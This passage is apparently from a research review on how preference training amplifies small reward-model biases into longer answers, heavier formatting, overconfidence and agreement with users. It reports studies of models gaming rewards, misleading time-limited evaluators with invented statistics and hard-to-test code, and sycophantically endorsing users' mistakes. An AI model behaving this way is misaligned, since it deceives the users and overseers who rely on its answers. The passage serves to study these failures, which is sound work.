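| Qwen3-4B | 256 | 265 | 65% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 16 | 263 | 70% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 64 | 263 | 72% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 256 | 267 | 74% |

Choosing from sixteen times as many candidates lengthened Qwen's answers by 8% and Llama's by less than 2%. The bell-curve calculation predicts slow growth, since the expected best score rises by about 1.8 standard deviations between n = 1 and n = 16, but by only about 1.1 more between n = 16 and n = 256. Liu and colleagues didn't report n = 1 for this test, so their results leave out the range where selection should have changed length most.

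Over 80 rounds of GRPO training against the same reward model, Qwen's average answer grew from 274 to 331 words, and the share judged too verbose rose from 53% to 74%. Llama's average grew only from 301 to 318. The untrained averages are higher than any of the best-of-n averages, so the two tests probably used different prompts or sampling settings, and only the changes within each test are worth comparing. For Qwen, at least, training added far more words than increasing the number of candidates from 16 to 256 did.

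### What selection cannot reach

The weight $nU^{n-1}$ is never larger than $n$, so best-of-16 can't make any answer or trait more than 16 times as common as it is under the reference policy. If the reference policy puts a summary table in one in a thousand answers about eggs, best-of-16 can raise that to at most 1.6%, even if the reward depends only on the table.

Training has no such cap, because the policy that produces the candidates changes. Once a few answers with tables have been rewarded, PPO makes the policy write more of them, so the next batch contains more tables to reward. Length can keep growing in the same way. A policy whose longest answers are 150 tokens can learn to write 150 regularly, and some of its answers will then reach 180. Best-of-n samples from the original policy for every question, so its gains don't accumulate.

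If the lengths of answers to a given prompt follow a bell curve, the WebGPT gain of 41 tokens from taking the longest of eight answers implies a standard deviation of about 29 tokens. PPO's average of 230 tokens is then 4.5 standard deviations above the starting point, and matching it by selection would require taking the longest of nearly 200,000 answers. Real length distributions often have a long upper tail, which would lower that number, perhaps by a lot, but it would have to fall enormously before it became practical to generate enough candidates for each question.

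Developers can remove this limit by training the model on the selected answers. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* notes that Llama 2's developers fine-tuned it further on best-of-n outputs, and that several later methods train a model to imitate best-of-n directly. If a model learned to reproduce the 26% rate of bullets from best-of-16, the next round of selection would start at 26% instead of 20%.

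## How answers grew longer under PPO

The best-documented case of a slight bias in preference labels followed by a large change in behavior is a set of PPO runs from 2023. Singhal and colleagues started with public versions of Llama-7B, a small open model now several generations old, already fine-tuned on example answers. They trained these versions on three datasets for 150 to 200 steps, with a KL penalty of β = 0.04. Training for up to 400 steps generally brought no further improvement. They then sampled answers to 500 held-out prompts per dataset.

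The average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, although the longer answer was preferred in only 55.7% of the labeled pairs. It grew from 203 to 257 tokens on Stack Exchange and from 59 to 94 on RLCD.

One WebGPT question is why adults don't roll out of bed. Before PPO, the model answered in one sentence about muscle memory. After PPO, it wrote a long paragraph that also covered discomfort, safety, personal choice and medical conditions, and concluded that staying in bed is mostly a matter of choice and comfort.

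Length limits affect these averages. Answers were capped at 156 tokens during training on WebGPT but at 256 at test time, so the finished policy typically wrote longer answers at test time than any the reward model had scored. The Stack Exchange average reached 256 tokens, so almost every answer there must have hit the limit, and the policy would have written more without it.

Shen and colleagues ran PPO on 7-billion-parameter models with Anthropic's dialogue data in the same year, and they too traced wordier answers to the reward model.

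### Comparing answers of similar length

Rewards rose along with length. To estimate how much rewards would have risen if lengths had stayed the same, Singhal and colleagues grouped the answers from before and after PPO into length bands 20 tokens wide and measured the change in average reward within each band. They then averaged these changes, giving more weight to bands with more answers.

Suppose all answers about eggs are either short or long, and short ones score 0 on average while long ones score 1. If PPO raises the share of long answers from 20% to 80%, the average reward rises from 0.2 to 0.8, even though neither kind of answer has improved. If PPO also raises the average score of each kind by 0.1, the total gain is 0.7, and six-sevenths of it comes from the shift to long answers.

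| Dataset | Total reward gain | Gain within length bands | Share not due to length |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 0.82 | 0.02 | 2% |
| Stack Exchange | 0.89 | 0.48 | 53% |
| RLCD | 0.94 | 0.25 | 27% |

On WebGPT, nearly all of the gain came from a shift to longer answers. Singhal and colleagues suggest that Stack Exchange was different because its starting answers had little room to grow longer, and because the quality of a technical answer may depend more on features other than length.

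The method needs answers of similar length from both models, but WebGPT and Stack Exchange had few, so Singhal and colleagues repeated the analysis with β tripled to 0.12. This kept WebGPT answers to an average of 120 tokens. The share of the gain not due to length was then 15% on WebGPT, 19% on RLCD and 57% on Stack Exchange, so length still accounted for most of the gain on the first two.

A longer answer may score higher because it contains more information, and the band analysis counts that as an effect of length. The 98% of WebGPT's gain that it attributes to length may therefore include the effect of added information as well as padding.

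These runs allow a rough check of the earlier formula for length, $w\sigma^2/\beta$. On WebGPT, 0.80 of the reward gain came with 130 extra tokens, or about 0.006 per token. With the standard deviation of 29 tokens estimated earlier, the formula predicts a rise of about 130 tokens, which matches the actual rise. On RLCD, 0.69 of the gain came with 35 extra tokens, or about 0.02 per token. The longest-of-eight result for RLCD implies a standard deviation of about 41 tokens, so the formula predicts a rise of roughly 800 tokens, far more than the actual 35. Training capped answers at 156 tokens on both datasets and ran for a few hundred steps at most, so the match on WebGPT is probably a coincidence.

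### A reward for length alone

Singhal and colleagues next replaced the reward model with a formula that only counts tokens:

$$R^*(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

The reward depends only on an answer's length relative to a target $L$, which was 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack Exchange and 120 for RLCD. For WebGPT, an answer of exactly 156 tokens gets the maximum reward of 1, and answers of 78 or 234 tokens both get 0.5.

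Twelve simulated annotators, built on OpenAI models of the time such as GPT-4, then compared each trained policy's answers with those of the starting model. The table gives the average length and the win rate.

| Dataset | Learned reward | Length-only reward | Length-only reward, no KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 230 tokens, 58% | 118 tokens, 56% | 167 tokens, 53% |
| Stack Exchange | 257 tokens, 58% | 252 tokens, 59% | 248 tokens, 58% |
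| RLCD | 94 tokens, 63% | 98 tokens, 64% | 163 tokens, 51% |

With 500 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 2 points, so the learned reward did no better than the token count on any dataset. On WebGPT, the length-only policy had almost the same win rate with 18 extra tokens per answer instead of 130.

The results don't all fit the explanation that judges simply like long answers, a possibility Singhal and colleagues acknowledge. On RLCD, training on length without a KL penalty produced much longer answers than training with one, but these longer answers won only 51% of comparisons. On WebGPT and RLCD, the longest of eight ordinary answers was longer than the length-only policy's answers, yet judges showed no clear preference for it.

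Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty may lead the policy to reach the target length with more description instead of repetitive filler, because filler would take it far from the reference policy. They did not test this directly.

Extra length can also come with a better answer. Another WebGPT prompt is a question about which mixture a magnet will separate. The starting model chose paper and plastic cups. The model trained on the learned reward correctly chose iron and aluminum nails and explained, at more length than necessary, why each of the other options was wrong.

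Beating the starting model is weak evidence that the policy learned anything about quality from the reward model, since a reward that didn't measure quality produced the same win rates. The experiment doesn't rule out real improvement from PPO.

### Length bias in automated judges

GPT-4's early reputation for favoring long answers as a judge had some basis. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Ermon and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier comparison of 13-billion-parameter models in which win rates correlated at 0.96 with the average number of unique tokens in an answer. Better models may also use a wider vocabulary, so the correlation doesn't measure the judge's bias alone.

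Later test results are more mixed. *Judging the Judges* (2026) gave five AI judges pairs in which one answer was a padded version of the other. Three judges preferred the padded version, Claude leaned toward the shorter one, and GPT-4o was nearly neutral. When the shorter answer was a truncated version of the longer one, every judge chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time. A judge can therefore recognize when extra text is useful and still prefer padded answers.

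The wording of the judge's instructions may matter too. Most of the six judges in *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* (2025) scored wordy answers slightly lower than clean ones when using a detailed rubric. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found almost no length bias in 21 judges on MT-Bench, a set of chat questions, but it used only one rubric and warns against assuming that the result holds for other tasks.

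Answer length still confounds some recent evaluations. *BA-DPO* (2026) compares training methods on human preference labels. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the longer a method's answers were, the higher the judge's average score, so a lower score could mean worse answers or only shorter ones.

AlpacaEval now has a length-controlled win rate, which Zhao and colleagues describe as the win rate against fixed reference answers after a correction for length bias in GPT-4's judgments. The correction can change which training method looks best, as results from Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, show for a 13-billion-parameter model:

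| Training | Average length | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 262 tokens | 5.1% | 10.0% |
| DPO | 372 tokens | 10.7% | 15.0% |
| Iterative DPO | 400 tokens | 12.2% | 14.2% |

DPO doubles the starting model's raw win rate but raises its length-corrected win rate by only half, so much of the apparent progress came from longer answers, though some of it was real. Iterative DPO, which updates the reference policy during training, beats ordinary DPO on raw win rate but falls slightly behind after correction. Park and colleagues describe a similar change on the AlpacaEval leaderboard, where the best open models matched strong closed ones on raw win rate but fell well behind after correction.

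### Could DPO lengthen answers by itself?

All of this assumes that the policy learned to write longer answers because the reward favored length. But some training algorithms may lengthen answers even when the preference labels don't favor length.

DPO makes answers longer. In Anthropic's dialogue data, preferred answers averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7. Park and colleagues used DPO to train a 2.8-billion-parameter model on these data, and its answers were on average about twice as long as either group. Models trained with a smaller β wrote longer answers, as the theory predicts. On Singhal and colleagues' datasets, DPO raised the average length from 100 to 164 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 248 on Stack Exchange and from 59 to 68 on RLCD.

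Lu and colleagues attribute part of this growth to the way DPO adds up probabilities. The quantity inside its loss is a sum over the tokens of each answer:

$$\beta \sum_{t=1}^{T_w} \log \frac{\pi(y_w^t \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w^t \mid x)} \;-\; \beta \sum_{t=1}^{T_l} \log \frac{\pi(y_l^t \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l^t \mid x)}$$

Here $y_w$ is the preferred answer, with $T_w$ tokens, and $y_l$ is the rejected one, with $T_l$. Suppose training has made every token in both answers about 1% more likely. A preferred answer of 300 tokens then has a sum of about 3, and a rejected answer of 100 tokens has a sum of about 1. The preferred answer appears well ahead, although the change per token is the same in both. Lu and colleagues argue that long preferred answers therefore influence training too much and short ones too little.

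Using the sum is correct because the log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, and DPO's derivation depends on this. In practice, though, the sum could make a trained model wordier than the labels alone would.

Lu and colleagues kept the same labels but replaced DPO's loss with SamPO, which samples the same number of tokens from both answers before summing. On the 13-billion-parameter model, DPO lengthened answers by 110 tokens and SamPO by 77, so summing over unequal numbers of tokens seems to account for about 30% of the growth in this case.

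They also trained on 27,000 pairs in which the preferred answer was always the shorter one. The model averaged 40.6 on five benchmarks with ordinary DPO and 49.7 with SamPO. The sum evidently hurts performance when the preferred answers are short, though this result concerns ability more than length.

In other comparisons, however, SamPO produced longer answers than DPO. When Lu and colleagues trained a small model to summarize Reddit posts, SamPO's summaries averaged 70 tokens and DPO's 54. *BA-DPO* found the same pattern with models of 0.5 billion and 8 billion parameters. The effect of the sum on length seems to depend on the data.

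Park and colleagues instead emphasize poor generalization. They found that the implicit reward of a DPO-trained policy was almost unrelated to length on the training data, but that length explained 30–46% of the reward's variance on the policy's own answers. Part of this effect may come from how the reward is calculated. A policy's own tokens are, on average, more probable under that policy than under the reference policy, so the implicit reward tends to grow with each token.

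None of this can explain the PPO results, because PPO receives one score for the whole answer from a separate reward model.

### Length normalization in GRPO and PPO

GRPO, a later relative of PPO, may make answers longer for a different reason. Each answer's advantage is how far its reward is above or below the average for its prompt. The original loss divides each answer's contribution by its length.

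*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) points out that dividing by answer length makes training discourage long wrong answers less strongly than short ones. If a wrong answer has an advantage of −1, each token receives −0.01 when the answer has 100 tokens but only −0.0025 when it has 400. Among correct answers, short ones get more encouragement per token.

Liu, Chen and colleagues separated this effect from label bias by removing the preference labels. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on math problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else, so raters' preferences couldn't affect the reward. Answers still grew longer, and with the original loss they kept growing after the reward had nearly stopped improving. With a corrected loss, Dr. GRPO, length stayed under control and wrong answers became much shorter. Dr. GRPO also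 stops dividing by the spread of rewards within the group, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of dividing by length.

*RL in Name Only?* (2025) also supports the focus on incorrect answers. It used a simpler fine-tuning method and found that models trained on both correct and incorrect answers wrote longer outputs than models trained only on correct ones.

The effect may be small early in training. *R²PO* (2026) reports that after 100 steps of GRPO, wrong answers to school math problems had grown from 281 to 295 tokens, while correct ones stayed at 212. The test covered only 100 problems, and the wrong answers after training may have come from harder ones, since a model that improves gets fewer of the easier problems wrong.

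A difference in length between wrong and right answers is not enough to show that the algorithm caused it. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) found such a gap under GRPO, but *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues, 2025) reports that wrong answers are longer in models with and without reinforcement learning. Hard problems may lead to both long answers and mistakes.

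Fatemi and colleagues also dispute part of the explanation. A longer answer has more terms in the sum as well as a larger divisor, so the division alone doesn't determine whether answers get longer or shorter. They argue instead that a negative advantage makes every token in a wrong answer less likely, including the one that ends it. If the model becomes less likely to stop at that point, its next attempt will tend to be longer.

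PPO can also produce a smaller loss for longer failures. It passes the final reward back through the answer, multiplying the signal by a factor, often 0.95, at each token. The total signal is then about 20 times the final reward, regardless of the answer's length. With a reward of −0.5, the signal averages −0.1 per token over 100 tokens but −0.01 over 1,000. This argument assumes that PPO's running prediction of the reward stays less negative than the reward itself.

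Fatemi and colleagues tested this by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on four olympiad problems that it never solved. Every answer received a reward of −0.5, yet answers grew longer as the loss fell. Because the rewards were identical, label bias can't have caused the growth. But this setup differs from ordinary RLHF, where rewards vary and many answers do better than expected.

Such effects may have occurred in Singhal and colleagues' runs. Liu, Chen and colleagues examined five open-source implementations of PPO and found that all of them divided the loss by answer length, although PPO's formula does not. One was TRL, the library Singhal and colleagues had used two years earlier.

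Even so, a control experiment suggests that the reward was the main reason answers grew longer. Singhal and colleagues trained another reward model to judge only whether answers were harmless. Its scores correlated at about −0.3 with length, presumably because a brief refusal is usually harmless, and PPO against it did not lengthen answers. If the algorithm alone had caused the growth, answers should have grown here too. The reward also seems to be the main cause because, when they tried to balance the Stack Exchange labels by length, PPO's answers were shorter than the starting model's. The algorithm may still have added to the growth when the reward already favored length.

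### Length in training runs from 2025 and 2026

Answers still grow in some recent runs with preference rewards. In the *BiasReducer* runs described earlier, one policy's answers grew by about a fifth and another's by 6%. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) call such growth a persistent flaw of reinforcement learning and attribute it in RLHF to reward models that favor verbosity. When they trained Qwen3-8B with a reward that shrinks as answers get longer, the model kept the reward gains of ordinary GRPO with significantly fewer tokens. Ordinary GRPO had therefore made answers longer than a high reward required.

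Rewards based on written criteria can also favor length. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that average answer length rose from 2,086 to 5,778 characters in one set of runs and from 2,067 to 3,444 on health questions. Longer answers met more of the criteria for including something, such as a particular fact or warning, but length had essentially no relationship with meeting criteria for leaving something out. The paper reports this as a correlation and does not claim to have shown the cause. A rubric made mostly of things to include may therefore reward length even if the people who wrote it don't prefer long answers.

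*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) found similar growth with many AI graders. Average answer length rose from about 1,900 tokens to about 4,900 on law questions, and from about 2,400 to about 4,900 on finance questions. The runs had no effective KL penalty to discourage such a large change. Some of the added length may be useful detail, since the study did not separate it from padding. In one run, answers instead shrank from 808 tokens to about one token within 40 steps.

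Other runs produce steadily shorter answers. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports falling median lengths for Qwen3 8B and GLM4 9B, whether the rewards were all accurate or some were deliberately wrong. It suggests that shorter answers may help a model finish within its token limit. In *NGRPO* (2025), test answers also shrank under PPO, GRPO and another variant, DAPO.

Dividing by length could help shorten answers as well as lengthen them. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that when most sampled answers are correct, the stronger push toward short correct answers outweighs the weaker penalty on long wrong ones. The same rule would then lengthen answers on hard problems and shorten them on easy ones. The paper finds the shortening especially strong in GSPO, a relative of GRPO whose updates come mostly from correct answers.

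Answers have been getting longer across the industry. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) cites a 2025 analysis by the research group Epoch AI, which found that average output length on benchmark questions grew about 2.2-fold a year for ordinary models and about 5-fold for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. These figures compare different models released over time, so we can't tell from them how much of the growth came from preference labels, the training algorithm, or developers wanting their models to reason for longer.

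## Formatting, confident tone and agreement under optimization

Length is hard to study because some training algorithms lengthen answers by themselves and longer answers usually contain more information. Bold text avoids both problems, since dividing a loss by answer length does not reward bold, and removing the bold leaves the content intact.

### Policies trained toward bold text and lists

Zhang and colleagues trained policies against the reward model they had deliberately biased toward both bold text and lists. They started with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that had learned from example answers but not preferences, and almost never used bold.

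The study compared three training methods. For offline DPO, the starting model generated five answers to each of 60,000 prompts, and DPO trained on the pairs of answers that the reward model scored highest and lowest. Iterative DPO split the same prompts into three rounds of 20,000 and used the latest policy to generate the answers for each round. In PPO, the reward model scored new answers from the policy throughout training.

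| Training | Answers with bold text | Answers with lists | Length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.4% | 27.0% | 10.2% |
| Offline DPO | 4.2% | 44.8% | 21.4% |
| Iterative DPO | 26.9% | 55.6% | 33.1% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% | 28.8% |

Iterative DPO made bold text about 73 times as common. Matching this with best-of-n sampling would take at least 73 candidates per question.

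Lists spread much less than bold text. Under iterative DPO, the log-odds of bold text rose by 4.6 and those of lists by 1.2, although the reward model had favored the two formats about equally often on matched pairs (83% for bold and 80% for lists). One possible reason is that the reward gap was larger for bold, which those percentages don't measure. Another is that the use of lists depends mostly on the question, which would leave few answers for training to change.

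After its first round, on 20,000 prompts, iterative DPO was about as biased as offline DPO trained on all 60,000. Zhang and colleagues conclude that more data from the same policy adds little beyond a certain point, while fresh answers let the policy keep finding and exploiting what the reward model scores highly.

That may be right, but the online methods were also less constrained. Iterative DPO replaced the reference policy after every round, which lets the increases in log-odds add up. If all three rounds had raised the log-odds of bold text by as much as offline DPO did, the final rate would have been 86%, compared with the actual 26.9%. Repetition alone could therefore explain why the iterative method went further. PPO started with a KL coefficient of 0.01, compared with 0.1 for the DPO runs. The two coefficients aren't strictly comparable, because DPO used only the reward model's rankings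 and PPO used its scores. Still, the experiment can't separate the effect of fresh sampling from that of stronger optimization.

The heavily formatted models also won more comparisons. AlpacaEval's judge is a version of GPT-4, which favors bold text and lists, and the length-controlled score corrects only for length, so these wins don't establish that the models' content improved. Accuracy on school math problems rose from 76.9% to 80.5% under iterative DPO and fell to 73.6% under PPO.

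To find out how much of the formatting came from the biased labels, Zhang and colleagues ran offline DPO on the same policy and prompts with four reward models. The policy, the Llama 3 chat model, already used a lot of bold text and lists. Both formats became more common with all four reward models, including the one whose training data contained no examples of either. But bold text increased more with the reward model trained on extra bold pairs than with the unbiased one, and both formats increased more with the reward model trained on both kinds of pairs.

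This comparison isolates the labels as a cause better than any other formatting experiment discussed here, because only the reward model's training data changed. But the formatted version won in every added pair, so the result doesn't show how much optimization would amplify a 55–45 preference.

Two models from open-source projects suggest that ordinary preference data can have effects just as large. Both started from the same model as the runs in the table and used reward models trained on larger preference datasets. RLHFlow's iterative DPO model used bold text in 41.5% of its answers, more than any of those runs, and lists in 48.7%. OpenRLHF's PPO model used bold text in 7.9% and lists in 57.4%. The two projects used different data, reward models and algorithms, so this comparison can't show which of these caused the differences in formatting.

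### The experimental Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025, Meta announced its Llama 4 models and reported a Chatbot Arena score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" of one of them, Maverick (quoted in Willison, *Llama 4*). Meta released a different version for developers to download. LMArena, which runs Chatbot Arena, responded that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and that Meta should have made this clearer (quoted in Willison, 2025).

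LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's head-to-head comparisons. *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests but struggle* (The Decoder, 2025) reports that the model's answers were consistently longer and more formatted, with frequent emoticons. When LMArena corrected its leaderboard for style, the model fell from second place to fifth.

*Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, an LMArena analysis by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, extended that correction to emojis and emotional tone. An AI classifier labeled the tone of each answer, and a logistic regression estimated how much each feature contributed to winning votes. Positive answers beat neutral ones 59% of the time, and very positive answers did so 64% of the time. The experimental Maverick and xAI's Grok-3 dropped in the corrected ranking, while Anthropic's more subdued Claude 3.7 rose.

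Length had the largest coefficient in the regression, at 0.24. No other coefficient exceeded 0.05 in either direction, and the one for emojis was close to zero. If these estimates are right, Maverick's longer answers raised its score more than its emojis, which had little effect. Chen and colleagues caution that the analysis is observational, so any apparent effect of a cheerful tone may partly reflect better answers.

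The standard version of Maverick did much worse and, according to Neowin's *Llama 4 maverick*, ranked below rivals that were months old. The customization evidently helped with voters, but it may also have improved the answers' content.

The case is weak evidence that training amplified a slight preference. Meta labeled the entry as optimized for conversation, according to Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, but these accounts don't explain how Meta optimized it. Training on people's votes could produce long, cheerful answers, but so could an instruction to be chatty. Someone at Meta may have chosen that style because they knew Arena voters like it.

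### A reward for goblins

ChatGPT began to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in answers that had nothing to do with them. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* traces the habit to training for an optional "Nerdy" personality, in which the company "unknowingly" gave especially high rewards to metaphors with creatures.

OpenAI first clearly saw ChatGPT's goblin obsession in November 2025, after launching GPT-5.1. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* reports that the habit became more noticeable after GPT-5.4. Users could select the Nerdy personality until March 2026.

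Gizmodo's *The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us* explains that OpenAI used its coding agent to compare training outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs that didn't. One reward signal gave higher scores to outputs that mentioned the creatures than to otherwise similar ones. Few real products offer such direct evidence that a policy picked up a trait because the reward favored it.

Nobody has shown that people labeling answers preferred the ones that mentioned goblins, even slightly. The published explanation concerns the reward, and a developer could build a reward for playful language without asking any rater to compare two answers.

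The habit also spread to users who had not chosen the Nerdy personality. The formula for the best policy treats every prompt separately, so a reward given only under one setting should change only the answers under that setting. But a language model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so what it learns in one context can affect its answers in others. According to OpenAI, later stages of training can also reinforce a rewarded habit elsewhere. A small gap measured on one kind of prompt may therefore underestimate how many answers will change.

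### Stated confidence

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, studied stated confidence by asking models to follow each answer with a rating from 0 to 10 of how sure they were. On a set of common-sense questions, two preference-trained models, one trained with PPO and one with DPO, gave mostly high ratings. The versions from before that training used more of the scale.

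Leng and colleagues suspected that reward models favor confident answers. They took answers from RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, and added a line to each giving either a high confidence rating (7 to 10) or a low one (0 to 3). When two copies of an answer differed only in this rating, the reward models consistently preferred the copy with the high rating, whether the answer was good or bad. When the good answer had the low rating and the bad answer had the high one, the models picked the bad answer much more often than they did without ratings.

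Standard preference datasets rarely contain explicit confidence ratings, as Leng and colleagues point out, so this bias probably didn't come from raters favoring high ones. The reward models may have generalized from a preference for assertive wording, or may have treated "Confidence: 9" as a good grade. The study doesn't test either explanation.

Leng and colleagues measured the effect on policies with expected calibration error, which groups answers by stated confidence and averages the difference between confidence and accuracy across the groups. A model that states 90% confidence and is right 60% of the time has an error of 30 points. The table shows the results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that answered without writing out its reasoning.

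| Benchmark | Starting model | PPO | PPO with confidence prompts | The same, with a recalibrated reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions (SciQ) | 9.3 | 6.8 | 9.6 | 2.7 |
| Common sense (CommonsenseQA) | 20.8 | 17.3 | 22.2 | 12.1 |
| Professional knowledge (MMLU) | 43.1 | 40.8 | 49.5 | 38.5 |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 46.1 | 42.5 | 54.8 | 39.9 |
| Object counting | 50.5 | 50.8 | 49.7 | 47.9 |
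| School math (GSM8K) | 86.1 | 88.4 | 89.5 | 83.9 |

Ordinary PPO had mixed effects on calibration, although the paper describes it as harmful. Calibration error fell on four of these six benchmarks, and on five of six when the model reasoned before answering. Accuracy usually rose, which narrows the gap between accuracy and high confidence even if confidence doesn't change.

If a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its average stated confidence equals its accuracy plus its calibration error. The starting model answered 41.1% of TruthfulQA questions correctly, and by this estimate its average confidence was about 87% before PPO and 89% after. Estimated confidence rose on all six benchmarks, by 0.2 to 1.8 points. Ordinary PPO seems to have made this model slightly more confident, though its confidence was already so high that it had little room to rise.

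The third training run had a much larger effect. Leng and colleagues added a request for a confidence rating to a quarter of the single-turn training prompts, so the policy gave ratings during training and received rewards for them. Its estimated confidence on TruthfulQA reached 99%. On the science questions, its ratings also stopped distinguishing correct answers from wrong ones. The starting model had a 61% chance of rating a random correct answer higher than a random wrong one, counting ties as half. After this training, the chance was 50%, the same as for a model that always answered "10".

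For the last column, Leng and colleagues trained the reward model to score high confidence ratings above low ones on good answers and below them on bad answers, then repeated the run with the same prompts. Calibration error was lower on every benchmark, and the estimated confidence on TruthfulQA fell back to about 87%. Only the reward model differed between the two runs, so its bias toward high ratings must have caused much of the overconfidence. They also tried keeping the original reward model and adjusting the reward during PPO, raising it for confident good answers and lowering it for confident bad ones. This reduced calibration error too.

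The experiment is therefore good evidence that a reward gap affects a policy's behavior, but it provides little evidence about how labels produce that gap. It also concerns numerical ratings, which few users request. Ordinary hedging matters more in practice. Fein and colleagues found in 2026 that newer reward models still penalize it, but they did not measure the resulting policies.

### Evaluators who approve wrong answers

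A policy's answers can also sound right without stating a level of confidence. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), people judged answers from models before and after PPO without knowing which model wrote each one. In the first task, the models chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for their choice. In the second, they wrote a program for a competition-style problem.

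Wen and colleagues hired 35 experienced readers for the passages and 10 students with programming experience for the code. The readers had three minutes per question, while the programmers had ten and could write and run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
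|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, reward model from judgments of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Passages, reward model from Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, passing two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, while true accuracy barely changed. In the first, evaluators ended up wrong 58.5% of the time on a choice between two options, which is worse than random guessing. The last column covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it is a fair test of how convincing the wrong answers were.

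The evaluators were still careful. Readers used their full three minutes for both models, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's code (558 seconds against 540). Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of evaluators, depending on the task, so the result was not due to a few gullible people.

The trained models' wrong answers were better constructed than those of the untrained models. On questions about the passages, the untrained model sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other, while the trained model argued consistently and invented more plausible evidence. One of its answers used made-up economic statistics to support a false claim about publishing, and the evaluator cited those statistics as a reason to agree. The trained model's faulty programs were harder to read and often passed all the evaluators' tests.

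The time limits applied only to the people who judged the finished models, so this result does not prove that hurried raters teach models to bluff. The first reward model learned from evaluators who had no time limit, and the programming reward used no human judgments. Wen and colleagues based the programming reward on two simple tests because their pilot evaluators tended to check code that way. Its correlation with human verdicts was 0.59, close to the correlation of 0.63 between different evaluators' verdicts.

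All three rewards are incomplete measures of correctness. When Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness instead, accuracy improved and the model's wrong answers misled people far less often. That control is strong evidence that the choice of reward was responsible, but much weaker evidence that any particular trait of the answers was. The study did not vary tone separately, so it cannot show whether an invented statistic persuades because it sounds confident or because it looks like evidence.

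### Agreement with the user

Agreement is partly a matter of content, because telling users they are right about how long to boil an egg is a claim about eggs that can be false. If raters slightly prefer agreement, policy optimization may still make it more common, just as it may with bold text. Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for the habit of seeking approval at the expense of truth.

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) tested five AI assistants and found sycophancy in all of them. The assistants praised an argument more if the user claimed to like it, and often repeated a user's mistake about who had written a poem. When a user replied to an answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

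To see whether preference labels encourage this, Sharma and colleagues examined 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness data. They had GPT-4 compare the two answers on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, then used a regression to estimate how each feature affected human choices when the others were equal. Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the best predictors. Each feature's effect was small, changing the probability of being chosen by at most about 6 percentage points.

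A 56–44 preference corresponds to a reward gap of 0.24, which at β = 0.1 would multiply the odds of agreement by about 11. The effects of actual optimization were much less uniform. Sharma and colleagues found that biased feedback and the repetition of users' mistakes both increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, which used a reward model trained partly on these labels. But when they used the same reward model for best-of-n sampling, with up to 32 answers from an earlier model, the selected answers repeated users' mistakes less often as n grew and were less influenced by users' stated beliefs on factual questions.

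The regression helps explain this. Raters rewarded agreement when everything else was equal, but they also rewarded truthfulness. An answer that endorses a false belief gains reward for agreeing and loses reward for being untrue, so its overall reward gap can be negative even though the labels favor agreement. Whether agreement becomes more common therefore depends on the question. Shapira and colleagues later found the same dependence under best-of-n with other reward models.

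Sharma and colleagues made a second version of the reward model by adding, before each conversation, an exchange in which the user asked for truthful answers. The answers selected with this version were less sycophantic than those selected with the original.

"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" also collected 266 misconceptions and had a model write persuasive answers that endorsed them. The Claude 2 reward model scored these above short corrections 95% of the time. This figure partly reflects style, because the corrections gave no explanation, while the persuasive answers were the best of 4,096 attempts. When the corrections explained the error, the reward model usually scored them higher, but for the hardest misconceptions it still scored the false answer higher 45% of the time. Human raters, who couldn't look anything up, also became less reliable as the misconceptions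 got harder, so collecting more labels from the same raters would not fix the error on these questions.

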